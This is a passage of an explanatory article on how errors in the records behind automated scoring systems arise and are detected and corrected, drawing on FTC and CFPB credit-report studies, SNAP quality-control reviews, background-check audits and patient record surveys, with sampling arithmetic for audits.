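# How errors in automated scoring inputs are found and fixed: the evidence from credit reports and other records

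## What an input error is, and how a record becomes a decision

Automated scoring systems turn records about people into numbers or flags, and lenders, landlords, employers and public agencies act on the results. Credit scores are the most familiar example, and others include benefit checks, background screens and AI tools that rate people. An *input* is any piece of information about a person or case that such a system uses. An *input error* is an input that is false, incomplete, out of date or about someone else.

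American credit reporting offers a long record of such errors and of attempts to fix them. A *credit bureau* collects records on people's borrowing and sells reports on them, and three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, do this nationwide. The industry's word for the lenders, debt collectors and others that supply the records is *furnishers*. Congress gave people a right to dispute what the bureaus hold in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The scale is large. According to the CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a description of the industry by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, each of the three bureaus kept files on more than 200 million adults. About 10,000 furnishers sent updates on over 1.3 billion accounts a month. Errors are not rare either: in the national study that the FTC's *Report to Congress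 Under Section 319* (2015) summarises, 21% of participants had at least one report changed after a dispute. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law.)

### From the ledger to the refusal

Ana Morales, an invented borrower, pays her March credit card bill on time, but the bank's software credits the money to another customer's account. Ana's account shows no payment, so a month later the bank's ledger lists her as 30 days past due. The ledger is the *source record*, the original from which later entries come. The CFPB's list of furnisher faults includes misposted payments like this one, wrong credit limits, closed accounts listed as open, and payment records lost when one company transfers a loan to another.

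Once a month, the bank sends the bureaus a file covering all its active accounts, in a standard format called Metro 2. Ana's entry contains her name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (the nine-digit number that US institutions use to tell people apart), the status of the account and up to 24 months of payment history. The entry could contain a second error if a clerk swapped two digits of her Social Security number or if the application gave her name as "Annie". Most of the largest furnishers report to all three bureaus, so a single misposted payment usually produces three wrong entries.

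When the file arrives, the bureau's software checks it for blank fields, duplicates and contradictions, such as a new balance on an account that the bank had reported as closed. Ana's late payment is false, but the entry has none of these defects, and the bureau does not phone her or inspect the bank's books to verify it. Screening of this kind cannot catch a false entry that is complete and consistent with the rest of the bank's data.

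Next the bureau has to decide whose file the entry belongs in. It has no outside register to consult, so an algorithm compares the entry's identifying details with those already on file and picks the best match, sometimes even though some details differ. Ana's entry goes to the right file. If it had gone to the file of another Ana Morales, that woman's file would show a late payment on a card she never held.

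In June Ana applies for a car loan. The lender sends the bureau an inquiry with her details, the bureau finds her file and assembles a report, and a scoring model chosen by the lender turns the report into a number. The most common scores rank people by their chance of falling 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. The CFPB reproduces illustrative figures from FICO, the largest supplier of such models, in which one card payment 30 days late lowers a score of 780 by 90 to 110 points. Ana's score drops from 780 to between 670 and 690. The lender refuses her application because its cutoff is 700.

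An inquiry can introduce an error regardless of what the credit file contains. *Tyler Jordan Oatway v. Experian*, a court opinion on the legal research site Midpage, concerns a car dealership that submitted someone else's Social Security number for a customer. The document that came back showed "No record found" where the credit report should have been, and an identity check marked the customer as deceased.

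### The kinds of input error

Ana's late payment is a wrong value because the record identifies the right person and account but its content is false. Wrong values can also favor the borrower. If the bank had marked a delinquent account as current, Ana's score would be too high, the lender would bear the cost, and she would have little reason to complain.

A *mixed file* contains another person's records, and the usual explanation is loose matching. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019), a report from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticises the bureaus for accepting a match on seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number. According to the FTC, the number is often missing or mistyped, so the bureaus will accept one that does not match if the other details fit well enough. Stricter rules would mix fewer strangers' records together but would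 also leave more people with their history split across two files.

Strict matching does not prevent errors when the source record is wrong. Midpage's *Ahmed Hammoud v. Equifax Information* (2022) summarises a case in which a lawyer filed a father's bankruptcy petition with digits from the son's Social Security number. The lawyer corrected the mistake a day later, but Experian's system relied on an exact match of the number, and the petition stayed in the son's file for about nine years, until he tried to refinance a mortgage. Identity theft also puts a stranger's debts in a victim's file, because the thief supplies the victim's real details.

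A missing record is harder to see. When someone marries and changes her name, her newer accounts may be in a separate file until the bureau can link the two, and the absence of an account she has paid on time can lower her score. Other records are missing because nobody sent them to the bureau, so searching its database would not find them. Reporting to a bureau is voluntary, and the FTC gives rent payments as an example of information that would make a file more complete.

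A stale record was once accurate but is now out of date. The CFPB gives the example of a tax lien (a government claim on property for unpaid tax) that the file still shows as open after the person has paid it. Dates also matter because most negative items may stay on a report for only seven years. A debt collector who reports a later date for the original default restarts the seven-year period and makes an old debt look recent, a practice known as re-aging.

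Other disputes concern legal liability. The parties may agree on every event but disagree about whether a payment counted as late under the contract, or whether a buyer owes the last instalment on goods that never worked. The creditor's ledger can accurately record a claim that is legally invalid. Wu and colleagues describe consumers whose reports kept showing a debt after a court judgment or settlement had established that they did not owe it. In such a case, checking the report against the ledger would find no discrepancy.

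A score can also be wrong when every record in the file is correct. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, a coding error led the company to give lenders inaccurate scores. The agency's case page, CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, traces the error to "test code" that Equifax had introduced into a live scoring server. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) dates it to March 2022 and puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of thousands. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Because the score is an input to the lender's decision, this was an input error at the last step of the chain, and borrowers could not have found it by checking their files.

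Only some of these errors are *material errors*, meaning they could change the score or the decision. A misspelt maiden name rarely changes a score, while a false default can turn an approval into a refusal or cost thousands of dollars in interest.

### Faults that are not input errors

The test is whether better evidence about the person or case would change the input. Some complaints about scoring fail it.

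Suppose a model treats three car-loan inquiries in one week as three signs of financial distress, when the applicant was comparing prices. All three inquiries happened, so the error is in how the model uses them, and the remedy is a better model.

Bias can also arise from accurate data. The CFPB reports an argument that where lenders discriminate, minority borrowers end up in expensive loans, default more often as a result, and then have lower scores because their records accurately show those defaults. If the argument is right, it is a serious objection to scoring, and correcting every error in every file would not answer it.

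The third case is a true fact that a person would rather not have on file. People sometimes believe they paid a bill that they did not pay, fail to recognise an account that is theirs, or assume that settling a debt with a collector erases its history, which it does not. Complaints about accurate records, even sincere ones, are one reason the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors, and they are why a correction system needs a way to reject complaints.

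### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

Some duties apply before anyone complains. Federal law, in the U.S. Code, requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Because this duty concerns procedures, an error in a file does not by itself prove a breach. The Code also bars furnishers from reporting information they know or have reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and requires them to correct what they later find to be wrong. A bank that reports negative information must also notify the customer in writing no later than 30 days afterwards, though one notice covers later reports on the same account.

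Once the lender has refused Ana, the act lays down a sequence:

1. The lender sends an *adverse action notice*. Under the U.S. Code's rules for users of reports, it must give the score that the lender used and the name of the bureau, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and set out her rights to a free report and to a dispute.
2. Ana has 60 days to ask the bureau for the free copy of her report. She can also get one every 12 months without any refusal.
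3. She files a *dispute*, a formal statement that an item is wrong or incomplete. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to start with the bureau, enclose copies of their evidence, and contact the furnisher as well.
4. The bureau carries out a *reinvestigation*, free of charge and normally within 30 days. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives it five business days to pass the dispute and all relevant information to the furnisher, which must investigate and report back. If Ana sends further relevant material during the 30 days, the bureau may take up to 15 more. It may also stop early if it reasonably judges the dispute frivolous, but then it must give her its reasons.
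5. If the item proves inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must promptly correct or delete it. A furnisher that finds its own information wrong must also tell the other nationwide bureaus to which it sent the item.
6. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau sends Ana the result and a copy of the revised report. If the item stands, she may add a short statement of her side to the file.

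Under the fifth step, an item that cannot be verified must be deleted, so in principle the burden of proof lies with the companies that hold the record. Ana does not have to prove that she paid in March. This rule protects people whose creditors have lost the paperwork, but it also removes some true debts that nobody could document. A deletion after a dispute is therefore good evidence that the record was poorly documented, and somewhat weaker evidence that it was false. The rule's effect in practice depends on how much work goes into verifying an item, and the CFPB found serious failings at Equifax.

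### The four tasks of correction

Any mechanism for correcting inputs, under this act or elsewhere, has to perform four tasks: notice the error, establish the truth, change the record and repair the decision. The tasks have different requirements, and success at one does not ensure success at the next.

Ana will notice the error only if the refusal leads her to read her report. A bank that reconciled its payments properly could have noticed it in April, before any lender saw the entry. The truth should be easy to establish in her case, since her bank statement shows the March payment leaving her account and the card issuer can trace where it went. In a mixed file, the evidence has to show which person each entry belongs to, and a dispute over liability may have to go to court. Correcting the record means changing the bank's ledger and the entries at all three bureaus. If the bank changes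 only the bureau's copy, its next monthly file can put the late payment back.

The act does least about the fourth task. After a deletion, the bureau has to notify earlier recipients of the report only if Ana asks it to and names them. She can name anyone who received a report containing the item in the past six months, or in the past two years if an employer was checking her. A lender that receives the notice has no duty under these provisions to reconsider the application it refused, so Ana has to apply again, at whatever rate the lender is offering by then.

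## How many inputs are wrong, and how audits establish it

If Ana Morales reads her report and disputes the false late payment, her bureau learns of that error but not of any in the files of people who never looked. The *detection rate* of a mechanism is the number of errors it finds divided by the number that exist. If 1,000 entries are wrong and disputes expose 100 of them, the rate is 10%. The bureau can count only the 100 from its dispute log, so a company that knows only its own complaints cannot tell whether its detection rate is 10% or 90%.

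Trends in complaints are no better as a guide. Complaints to the CFPB about errors in credit reports rose from 165,129 in 2021 to 430,600 in 2023, according to *Credit Checkup* (2024), a study by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Errors may have increased, but complaints would also rise if more people read their reports, or if more of those who found a mistake knew where to complain.

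Error counts based on complaints can be far off, as an early attempt shows. In 1992 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, working for the bureaus' trade association, studied people whom lenders had refused. According to the FTC, 8% of them asked for their report, and 3% of those who received it got the refusal reversed. Multiplying the two gives 0.24%, a fair estimate of how often the process overturned a refusal. That figure could also estimate how many refusals were wrong only if the 92% who never asked for a report had no errors in theirs.

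A usable count of errors has to include cases that nobody complained about, so auditors must choose cases at random and check them against better evidence. They can get that evidence by asking the person the record describes, consulting the source record, or verifying the facts from scratch.

### Asking the person

In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports, and the main study appeared in December 2012. The three nationwide bureaus supplied a list of 200,100 randomly chosen people with credit files. FTC staff trimmed the list to reflect the relative size of each bureau and sent invitations to 28,549 people. Two pilot studies had attracted too many people with good scores, so staff divided the scoring scale into 25 bands and set a quota for each. They sent extra invitations to the lower bands, and offered people with below-average scores $75 to take part and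 others $25. Only 3.9% of those who received an invitation completed the study. That left 1,001 people with usable answers, and 2,968 reports between them.

Each participant went through the reports by telephone with a trained associate. This cleared up some suspected errors, such as an unfamiliar company name that belonged to an account the person did hold. An alleged error counted as material if it concerned the kind of information that scoring models use, such as late payments, balances or debts sent to collectors. The associate wrote a dispute letter for alleged material errors, and the participant signed it and posted it to the bureau as any other customer would.

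At least eight weeks later, the associate obtained the reports again to see what had changed. FICO had kept a frozen copy of each original file and rescored that copy with only the disputed items changed. This separated the effect of the corrections on the score from the changes that happen every month anyway, as balances fall and old entries expire.

| Result | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
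|---|---|---|
| Alleged a material error | 262 (26.2%) | 572 (19.3%) |
| Bureau changed at least one disputed item | 206 (20.6%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Bureau changed every disputed item | 97 (9.7%) | 229 (7.7%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (12.9%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

For more than half of the 129 people, the largest change on any of their three scores was under 20 points, though 27 people gained more than 50 points on at least one. A single point can lower a borrower's interest rate if it moves them into a better price band, while a 25-point gain within a band may change nothing. The row on risk tiers therefore comes closest to measuring harm.

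People with opposite views of the industry could both use these results, because one person in twenty is a small share but amounts to about ten million of the roughly 200 million people with credit files. In the FTC's press release, the head of its economics bureau called the numbers "eye-opening". The credit bureaus' trade association responded with a statement on PR Newswire, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, which stressed how few errors affected anyone's creditworthiness.

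The study also allows a rough estimate of how many people with correctable errors dispute them. The trade association's statement cites a CFPB finding that between 1.3% and 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. If about 20.6% have an error that a bureau would change on request, then at most 6% to 19% of those people file a dispute, and fewer if some disputes are mistaken. The comparison is crude because it counts disputes from a limited period but errors that may have been in files for years. But it suggests that most correctable errors are in the files of people who are not disputing them.

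### What a changed entry proves

The FTC calls an error "confirmed" when a bureau changed the item after a dispute, and it acknowledges that this is an inference. Bureaus must delete whatever furnishers fail to verify, and some furnishers may accept what the customer says. The 206 people are therefore best understood as those whose reports contained something that nobody could or would defend when asked. Most of those entries were probably wrong, but the study had no independent way to check.

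Participants in the study disputed 177 items that appeared in their files at all three bureaus, and the bureaus took different action on 30.5% of them. They also differed on 22.6% of the 199 disputed items that appeared at two bureaus. Because a debt either belonged to the participant or did not, at least one bureau must have reached the wrong answer in many of these cases, either by keeping a false entry or by deleting a true one, unless the bureaus held different versions of the entry.

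The count can therefore be too low as well as too high. Fifty-six people had every dispute rejected, and another 109 got some but not all of the changes they sought. If every allegation had been correct, scores would have risen on 11.6% of the reports instead of 6.6%. But when the FTC later interviewed 121 people with rejected disputes, 37 accepted that the original entry had been right.

Few errors in a person's favor appear in the results. After the disputes, scores rose on 195 reports and fell on 16. These counts are weak evidence of which errors bureaus make, because the procedure steered participants towards the harmful ones. Their reports highlighted the items that were lowering their scores. Associates warned them that a dispute could reduce a score, and referred them to FICO's help desk if a reduction was the only likely effect. People also have no reason to report that a default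 is missing from their file. The FTC therefore treats the 16 reports as a lower bound.

There may also be a real imbalance. A lender loses more by lending to someone who defaults than by rejecting someone who would have repaid, and the FTC suggests that this gives the bureaus uneven incentives. But a study that relies on people to report errors in their own files cannot measure this imbalance.

The study could also miss records that were absent from a file. If a store card that the participant had always paid on time was missing, the associate would learn of it only if the participant mentioned it. The study also could not catch a bureau sending a lender the wrong person's report, because it examined only the reports that participants obtained for themselves.

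### Why other surveys give other rates

The year before, the research group PERC had published a study with a similar design, funded by the bureaus' trade association. *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (Turner, Varghese and Walker, 2011) found that corrections moved 0.51% of reports into a better risk tier, and concluded that "consequential inaccuracies are rare". The FTC's best-known figure for the same outcome is 5.2%, about ten times as high. Most of that gap has identifiable causes.

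Much of the difference arises because PERC's rate is a share of reports and the FTC's 5.2% is a share of people. Most people have three reports, and an error may be in only one of them, so the rate per person is higher. Counted by report, the FTC's figure is 2.2%. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) warns journalists and policymakers against confusing the two measures, although its abstract gives the 2.2% as a share of participants.

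Differences in the help participants received explain another part of the gap. PERC gave people a written guide and left them to file their own disputes, and only about two-thirds of those who had spotted a possible error confirmed that they had filed. In the FTC study, 91% filed after an associate wrote the letter for them. Turner and colleagues calculate that with a dispute rate closer to the FTC's, their 0.51% would have been a little over 1%. That adjusted figure may be too high, because many of the PERC participants who did not plan to dispute said that the error was too minor or that they were unsure it was an error, so their disputes might have succeeded less often.

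The remaining difference is about two to one, and the samples probably explain much of it. PERC recruited from a market-research panel that matched the census on traits such as age, income and race, but not on credit scores. In its sample, 53% of people had scores above 800 on the VantageScore scale, which then ran from about 500 to 990, and 29% had scores below 700. In the bureaus' files, the shares were 42% and almost 38%. Files with low scores contain more negative entries that could be false, so a study that samples too few of these files will find too few errors. The two studies also used different scores and tier boundaries, so their results cannot be reconciled exactly.

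Participants in the industry-funded PERC study questioned something in 19.2% of their reports, compared with about 24% in the FTC study. Over a third of the doubts in the PERC study concerned only names, addresses and similar details, which do not affect a score. Industry funding did not produce PERC's low figure by hiding errors, but it may have had more influence on the choice of which figure to put forward.

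PERC also counted disputes by individual entry, which makes errors look very rare. Participants examined 81,238 accounts, collection items and public records, and disputed 435 of them, or 0.54%. A report in the study held about 21 such entries. If each had an independent 0.54% chance of being disputed, about 11% of reports would contain at least one disputed entry. The actual share was 5.4%, because errors tend to cluster in the same files. Likewise, when any score draws on many inputs, a substantial share of people can have a wrong record even if 99.5% of records are accurate.

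Consumer Reports has run studies with volunteers. According to *Witness Statement of Syed Ejaz* (Ejaz, 2021), nearly 6,000 people answered its call that year to check their credit reports, and 34% said they had found an error. Most of these errors were in personal details; 11% of participants reported a mistake about an account. In 2024, Consumer Reports found that 44% of those who obtained their reports saw an error, and 27% saw one concerning debts. These figures are weak evidence of a trend, because nobody tested the reported errors through disputes and the categories differ slightly. In 2024 the organisation also had a new partner, WorkMoney, a nonprofit that campaigns to lower household costs, which may have attracted different volunteers.

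In October 2023 Consumer Reports asked a nationally representative sample of 2,087 adults about credit reports. Of those who had ever checked a report, 11% had spotted an error, compared with 44% of the volunteers who checked theirs for Consumer Reports a few months later. The volunteers had just read their reports with instructions on what to look for, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. The survey respondents had to remember something they might have glanced at years earlier. The rate in the population is probably somewhere between the two figures.

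Volunteer studies also miss some people because of the errors the studies are meant to count. Consumer Reports' *Almost Half of Participants in Credit Checkup Study Find Errors* reports that 25% of those who signed up in 2024 never got their reports, in some cases because they could not pass the security questions. The bureaus draw those questions from the credit file, and Ejaz told Congress that some people could not answer them because the information behind them was wrong.

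The measured error rate depends heavily on how a study defines an error and whom it samples. In 2004 U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, announced that 79% of the reports it had surveyed contained "serious errors or other mistakes of some kind". It counted every inaccuracy, however trivial, and its sample was not nationally representative. The FTC's *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2008) describes a pilot study in which the dispute process confirmed material errors for 7 of 128 participants, or 5.5%. The pilot included too many people with high scores, and with only seven cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 11% from sampling error alone.

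### Comparing with source records

An auditor can check the database alone, without relying on people who may forget, misunderstand or lie about their own records. In 2003 economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined a random sample of 248,000 files from one bureau. According to the FTC's summary of their work, about a third of open credit card and similar accounts lacked a credit limit. A missing limit can lower a score, because software then substitutes the highest past balance, which makes the borrower seem closer to the limit. About 8% of all accounts still showed a debt although the lender had stopped sending updates. A check like this is cheap and can cover a whole database but, like the bureaus' own screening, it misses false entries that are complete and consistent.

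Comparing one database with another reveals a little more. In 2002 the Consumer Federation of America and a trade body for mortgage credit reporting compared the scores that the three bureaus produced for the same people. In 29% of cases, the highest and lowest scores were at least 50 points apart. Differences this large show that the files differ, but not which file is right. Lenders choose which bureaus to supply, so the three files could disagree even if none contained a false entry.

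To tell whether a record is wrong, an auditor needs the original, which for criminal records is the official report kept by the state. Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared the state reports of 101 people with two private background checks on each person. One check came from a company regulated by federal law, of the kind employers use, and the other came from an unregulated service. The regulated check had at least one false positive, meaning an entry that the state report did not support, for 60% of participants, and the unregulated check had at least one for 50%. False negatives, where the private check missed something in the state report, were more common. At least one appeared for 90% of participants on the regulated check and 92% on the unregulated one.

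These percentages come from a small group of people with criminal records, so they are weak evidence of how often a check on an ordinary job applicant goes wrong. The study is valuable for the second pair of figures, which covers omissions. Hardly any of the participants would have complained that a background check had left out a conviction. Comparing the check with its source finds omissions as readily as false accusations, because it does not rely on complaints.

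The method treats the source record as the truth, but source records also contain errors. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, by Adam Porton, Ashley Gromis and Matthew Desmond (2021), analysed 3.6 million eviction cases from courts in 12 states and found that, on average, 22% of the records either left it unclear how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. Landlords often buy screening reports that rely on such records. If a screening company copied the records perfectly, an auditor who compared the copies with the court files would report no errors, even though a tenant who had won in court might still appear to have been evicted.

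Private records also lag behind the public ones, so the date of the comparison is important. If a court seals a case on Monday and the auditor compares the files on Tuesday, the private company's copy counts as false, although it was correct on Sunday. But the copy is still false when an employer uses it to reject an applicant on Tuesday. An audit has to say which date it uses, and the date of the decision is usually the one that matters.

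### Verifying random cases from scratch

The most thorough audits establish the facts again, without relying on the person's word or the existing file. This is expensive, and few private companies do it. Government agencies in the United States do it every month for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food.

States run the program with federal money, and each state draws a random sample of the households that receive benefits. Reviewers interview the household, ask for documents such as pay slips and rent receipts, and contact employers or landlords where necessary. They then calculate what the household should have received. Federal reviewers repeat some of each state's reviews, and the Department of Agriculture adjusts the state's error rate according to how often the federal and state reviewers disagree. A separate sample covers households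 that the state turned down or removed from the program.

For fiscal year 2024, the department put the national payment error rate at 10.93% of benefits paid, down from 11.68% the year before. Overpayments were 9.26% of benefits and underpayments were 1.67%. The rate adds the two together, so a state that overpaid one family by $100 and underpaid another by $100 has made $200 of errors. The figure includes honest mistakes by households and mistakes by the agency, so it does not measure fraud. It is also not purely a rate of input errors, because a caseworker who applies the wrong rule to the right income produces a payment error too.

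Errors in SNAP mostly favor the household, whereas the errors the FTC found mostly hurt the consumer. SNAP overpayments exceed underpayments by more than 5 to 1 in dollars, while in the credit study, corrections that raised a score outnumbered those that lowered one by 12 to 1. The two systems may well err in different directions, but much of the contrast must come from the method. SNAP reviewers look into a household's income whether or not the household wants them to, while the FTC's associates looked into what the participants chose to challenge.

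SNAP reviews have had serious problems because states measure their own performance. For years the federal government paid bonuses to states with low error rates and fined those with high ones. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states were using review committees and private consultants to reduce the number of errors they reported. The department then found quality problems in the data of 42 of the 53 state agencies, and it published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle allegations that they had manipulated their reviews. The published rate later rose, partly because measurement had improved.

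States still have a financial reason to understate their errors, because a 2025 law will make those with an error rate of 6% or more pay a share of the benefits from fiscal year 2028. Federal re-reviews limit this understatement, but a federal reviewer who starts from the state's case file may miss what the state reviewer left out of it.

The design has other weaknesses. The rate leaves out households that cannot be found or refuse to cooperate, although their cases may be worse than average. It also leaves out errors below a monthly threshold, about $56 in 2024, so a shortfall of $50 a month does not count towards the published figure.

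### How many cases an audit needs

An audit examines a sample, so its result comes with a margin of error. The usual formula for a proportion *p* found in a random sample of *n* cases gives a 95% interval of

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the FTC's 206 people out of 1,001, *p* is 0.206 and the margin is 0.025, so the interval is about 18% to 23%. For the 52 people who moved to a better risk tier, the interval is 3.8% to 6.6%. Population size barely matters when it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 1,001 is about as informative for 200 million people as for 200,000. To halve the margin, the FTC would have needed about 4,000 participants.

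The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that everyone selected took part, but over 96% of the people who received the FTC's invitation did not. If people with an error in their file were twice as likely to accept as people without one, a finding of 20.6% among participants would mean a true rate of about 11%. If they were half as likely to accept, the true rate would be about 34%. Both figures are far outside the interval, and a larger sample with the same flaw would have narrowed the interval without correcting the bias.

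To check for this bias, the FTC used data from the bureaus to compare its participants with the people who had not responded. The two groups had similar numbers of late payments, delinquent accounts and debts in collection. Participants had somewhat more credit cards, larger instalment loans and more than twice as many accounts already under dispute. People with a grievance may therefore have been more willing to join, which would push the error rate up. But participants were also better educated than the population, which would push the rate down, because less educated participants had more errors. The agency expected the remaining bias to be modest. A twofold difference in willingness to join seems unlikely given how similar the groups were, but comparing files cannot rule it out.

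Auditors often need to know only whether a fault exists, not how common it is, and that takes far fewer files. If a fault is present in 2% of files, each random file has a 98% chance of being free of it, so the chance that 150 random files are all free of it is 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. A review of 150 files therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example. As a rule of thumb, the number of files needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault is 3 divided by the fault's frequency. That gives 150 files for a fault in one file in 50, and 3,000 for a fault in one file in 1,000.

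The rule also works in reverse. An auditor who checks 150 random files and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects no more than about 2% of them, which in a database of 200 million people is up to about four million. Finding one bad file among the 150 proves that the fault exists, but is compatible with any rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they catch it only 70% of the time, their chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of files in a sample of 150 falls from 95% to 88%. They have no chance of finding an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as Ana's late payment, however many files they read, unless they also check the lender's ledger.

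Random samples are weakest where a fault is concentrated in a small group. For example, a matching error might spoil 20% of the files in a group that makes up 1% of the population, such as people with a particular style of surname. The error would then affect 0.2% of all files, and a random sample of 150 would have only about a 26% chance of including an affected file. An auditor who suspects the group can sample it separately, and 15 files are then enough for a 96% chance. For a similar reason, the FTC sent extra invitations to people with low scores, which kept the group with the most errors from dropping out of the study.

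### Sparse records and unequal accuracy

Some groups have worse data than others. In the FTC study, white participants were less likely to have an error that changed their score, even after the FTC controlled for age, income and the score itself. The agency suspected that the difference came from what the files contained. Errors are common in collection accounts, and participants who were not white had an average of 2.57 of these accounts, compared with 0.72 for white participants. The FTC had only 129 score changes to analyse, too few to test this explanation properly.

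*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a much larger study, examined a different weakness in the data. It linked the credit files of 50 million anonymised people to property records and to information on income and ethnicity, then tested how well a person's score at the time of a mortgage application predicted a later default. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the economists used their defaults on other debts, such as car loans, after checking that the two kinds of default were closely correlated among approved borrowers.

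Credit scores were less informative about the default risk of minority and low-income applicants. The AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, was 7% to 9% lower for these groups.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap came from the scoring model or from the data. If a formula fitted mainly to the majority suited other groups badly, a separate formula for each group should close the gap. They tried separate formulas, gave the smaller groups more weight, and used machine-learning methods with hundreds of features from the credit files, but the gap barely changed. Differences in the files explained about half of it. Disadvantaged applicants more often had few accounts, short histories, little variety in their borrowing or a past default. Most of the rest of the gap was among people with no recorded default.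 To explain that part, the economists point to differences in which defaults lenders report and to the possibility that default is harder to predict in some groups.

They then estimated the effect of better data. In their model of mortgage lending, making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the differences in approval rates by up to about half. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as that the noise in scores follows a bell curve, and is less certain than the finding about predictive accuracy.

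An audit of entries would detect little of this. A file with two accounts, both accurately reported, matches the lenders' records, and its owner would find nothing to dispute. The weakness becomes visible only when someone compares scores with later outcomes, group by group. That comparison cannot identify the missing records, and some of the imprecision it finds may come from the unpredictability of people's lives, which no change to the files could fix.

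## When the person affected has to find the error

Few systems that score people have anything like SNAP's monthly random reviews. In credit reporting, an error usually stays in the file until the person it harms finds it and objects. That person has to learn that a record affected a decision, obtain the record, recognise the error, dispute it, and persist if the company refuses to correct it.

An example with invented rates shows how few errors are fixed when some people drop out at each step. Suppose 1,000 people each have one material error on file, and 60% of them (600) learn that a record counted against them. Half of those (300) obtain the record, and 60% of that group (180) recognise the error. Half of the 180 file a dispute, and the company corrects the error in 80% of those 90 cases, which fixes 72 errors and leaves 928. If half of the 18 people whose disputes failed tried again,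 and half of those succeeded, the total fixed would rise to 76 or 77.

The company in this example receives 90 disputes and makes 72 corrections, so its system appears to work. Perfect investigations would add only 18 corrections, while sending the record with every notice, so that all 600 people had it, would double the total to 144. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who request a record often already suspect a problem, and the additional readers might be less alert or less willing to complain.

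Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one describes the people who completed the previous step. The available studies cover different people and different parts of the chain, so multiplying their results would not give a real detection rate, but the studies do show where people drop out.

### Learning of the record and obtaining it

Lenders send adverse action notices only after they have used a credit report, so someone who does not apply for anything can have a false default on file for years without finding out.

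Dispute flags on credit accounts provide indirect evidence of long delays before people dispute errors. A lender that keeps reporting an account after the customer has disputed it must flag it as disputed. Sandler (2021) searched for these flags in about five million anonymised files from one bureau for the CFPB study *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*. The flagged accounts had been in the file for more than two years, on average, when the first flag appeared, ranging from an average of 741 days for store cards to 1,026 for student loans.

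These delays are what one would expect if most people read their files only when something prompts them to. They don't measure how long the errors lasted, though, since an account can be accurate for two years before a late payment is falsely recorded. Delays on student loans may also be long because borrowers have little to dispute until repayment starts.

Even being refused credit may not prompt people to check their report. Only 8% of refused applicants asked for theirs in the 1992 Arthur Andersen study. Reports are easier to get now, but a quarter of the Consumer Reports volunteers never got theirs. Patients have similar trouble with medical records. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (Freise, Neves and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of users of a London patient portal. Some had received an email about an update but couldn't find it when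 they logged in.

### Recognising an error

Entries from debt collectors are especially hard to judge because they often do not show where the debt came from. In the FTC study, participants said that 86% of the collection entries they disputed were not theirs. Interviewers who went back to participants a year later did not ask about these entries, reasoning that people would probably have nothing to add. Someone who sees an unfamiliar company name can easily dispute a debt they owe, or accept a stranger's debt as a bill they forgot.

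The interviewers did ask about ordinary accounts, such as credit cards, that participants had said were not theirs. They reached 51 of the 78 people who had said this, and 14 of the 51 now thought the account was or might be theirs. That is 27% of the people reached; the FTC reports 18% because it divides by all 78. A few participants turned out to be co-signers or authorised users of someone else's account.

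*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) uses a much larger sample, from a survey of patients at three American health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of those, 42.3% considered the worst mistake somewhat or very serious. The researchers did not check these reports against other evidence, and only about a fifth of the people invited responded.

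In the survey, 9.9% of people who had read one note had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Much of that gap presumably arises because more notes contain more mistakes. The share also differed by education. It was 12% among patients with a high-school education or less and 25.6% among those with a master's degree or doctorate. For serious mistakes, a gap by education remained after Bell and colleagues allowed for age, health and the number of notes read. The more educated patients are probably better at spotting mistakes, or more confident in calling something a mistake, since doctors are unlikely to make twice as many mistakes about them.

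Respondents who worked in health care found mistakes even more often, at 30.9% against 19.4% for everyone else. If their notes were no worse than other people's, other patients found mistakes only about 63% as often as health workers did. This comparison is crude, because health workers may read more notes and object to smaller faults, and they must miss some errors themselves. Still, it suggests that the 60% recognition rate in the illustration is not implausibly low.

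Part of the difficulty is how institutions present the record. In the London survey, 56 of 210 responses mentioned some trouble understanding it. Patients struggled with abbreviations and medical terms, and some did not know whether a result outside the normal range should worry them. One had been given graphs of blood test results but wanted the actual numbers.

### Deciding to dispute

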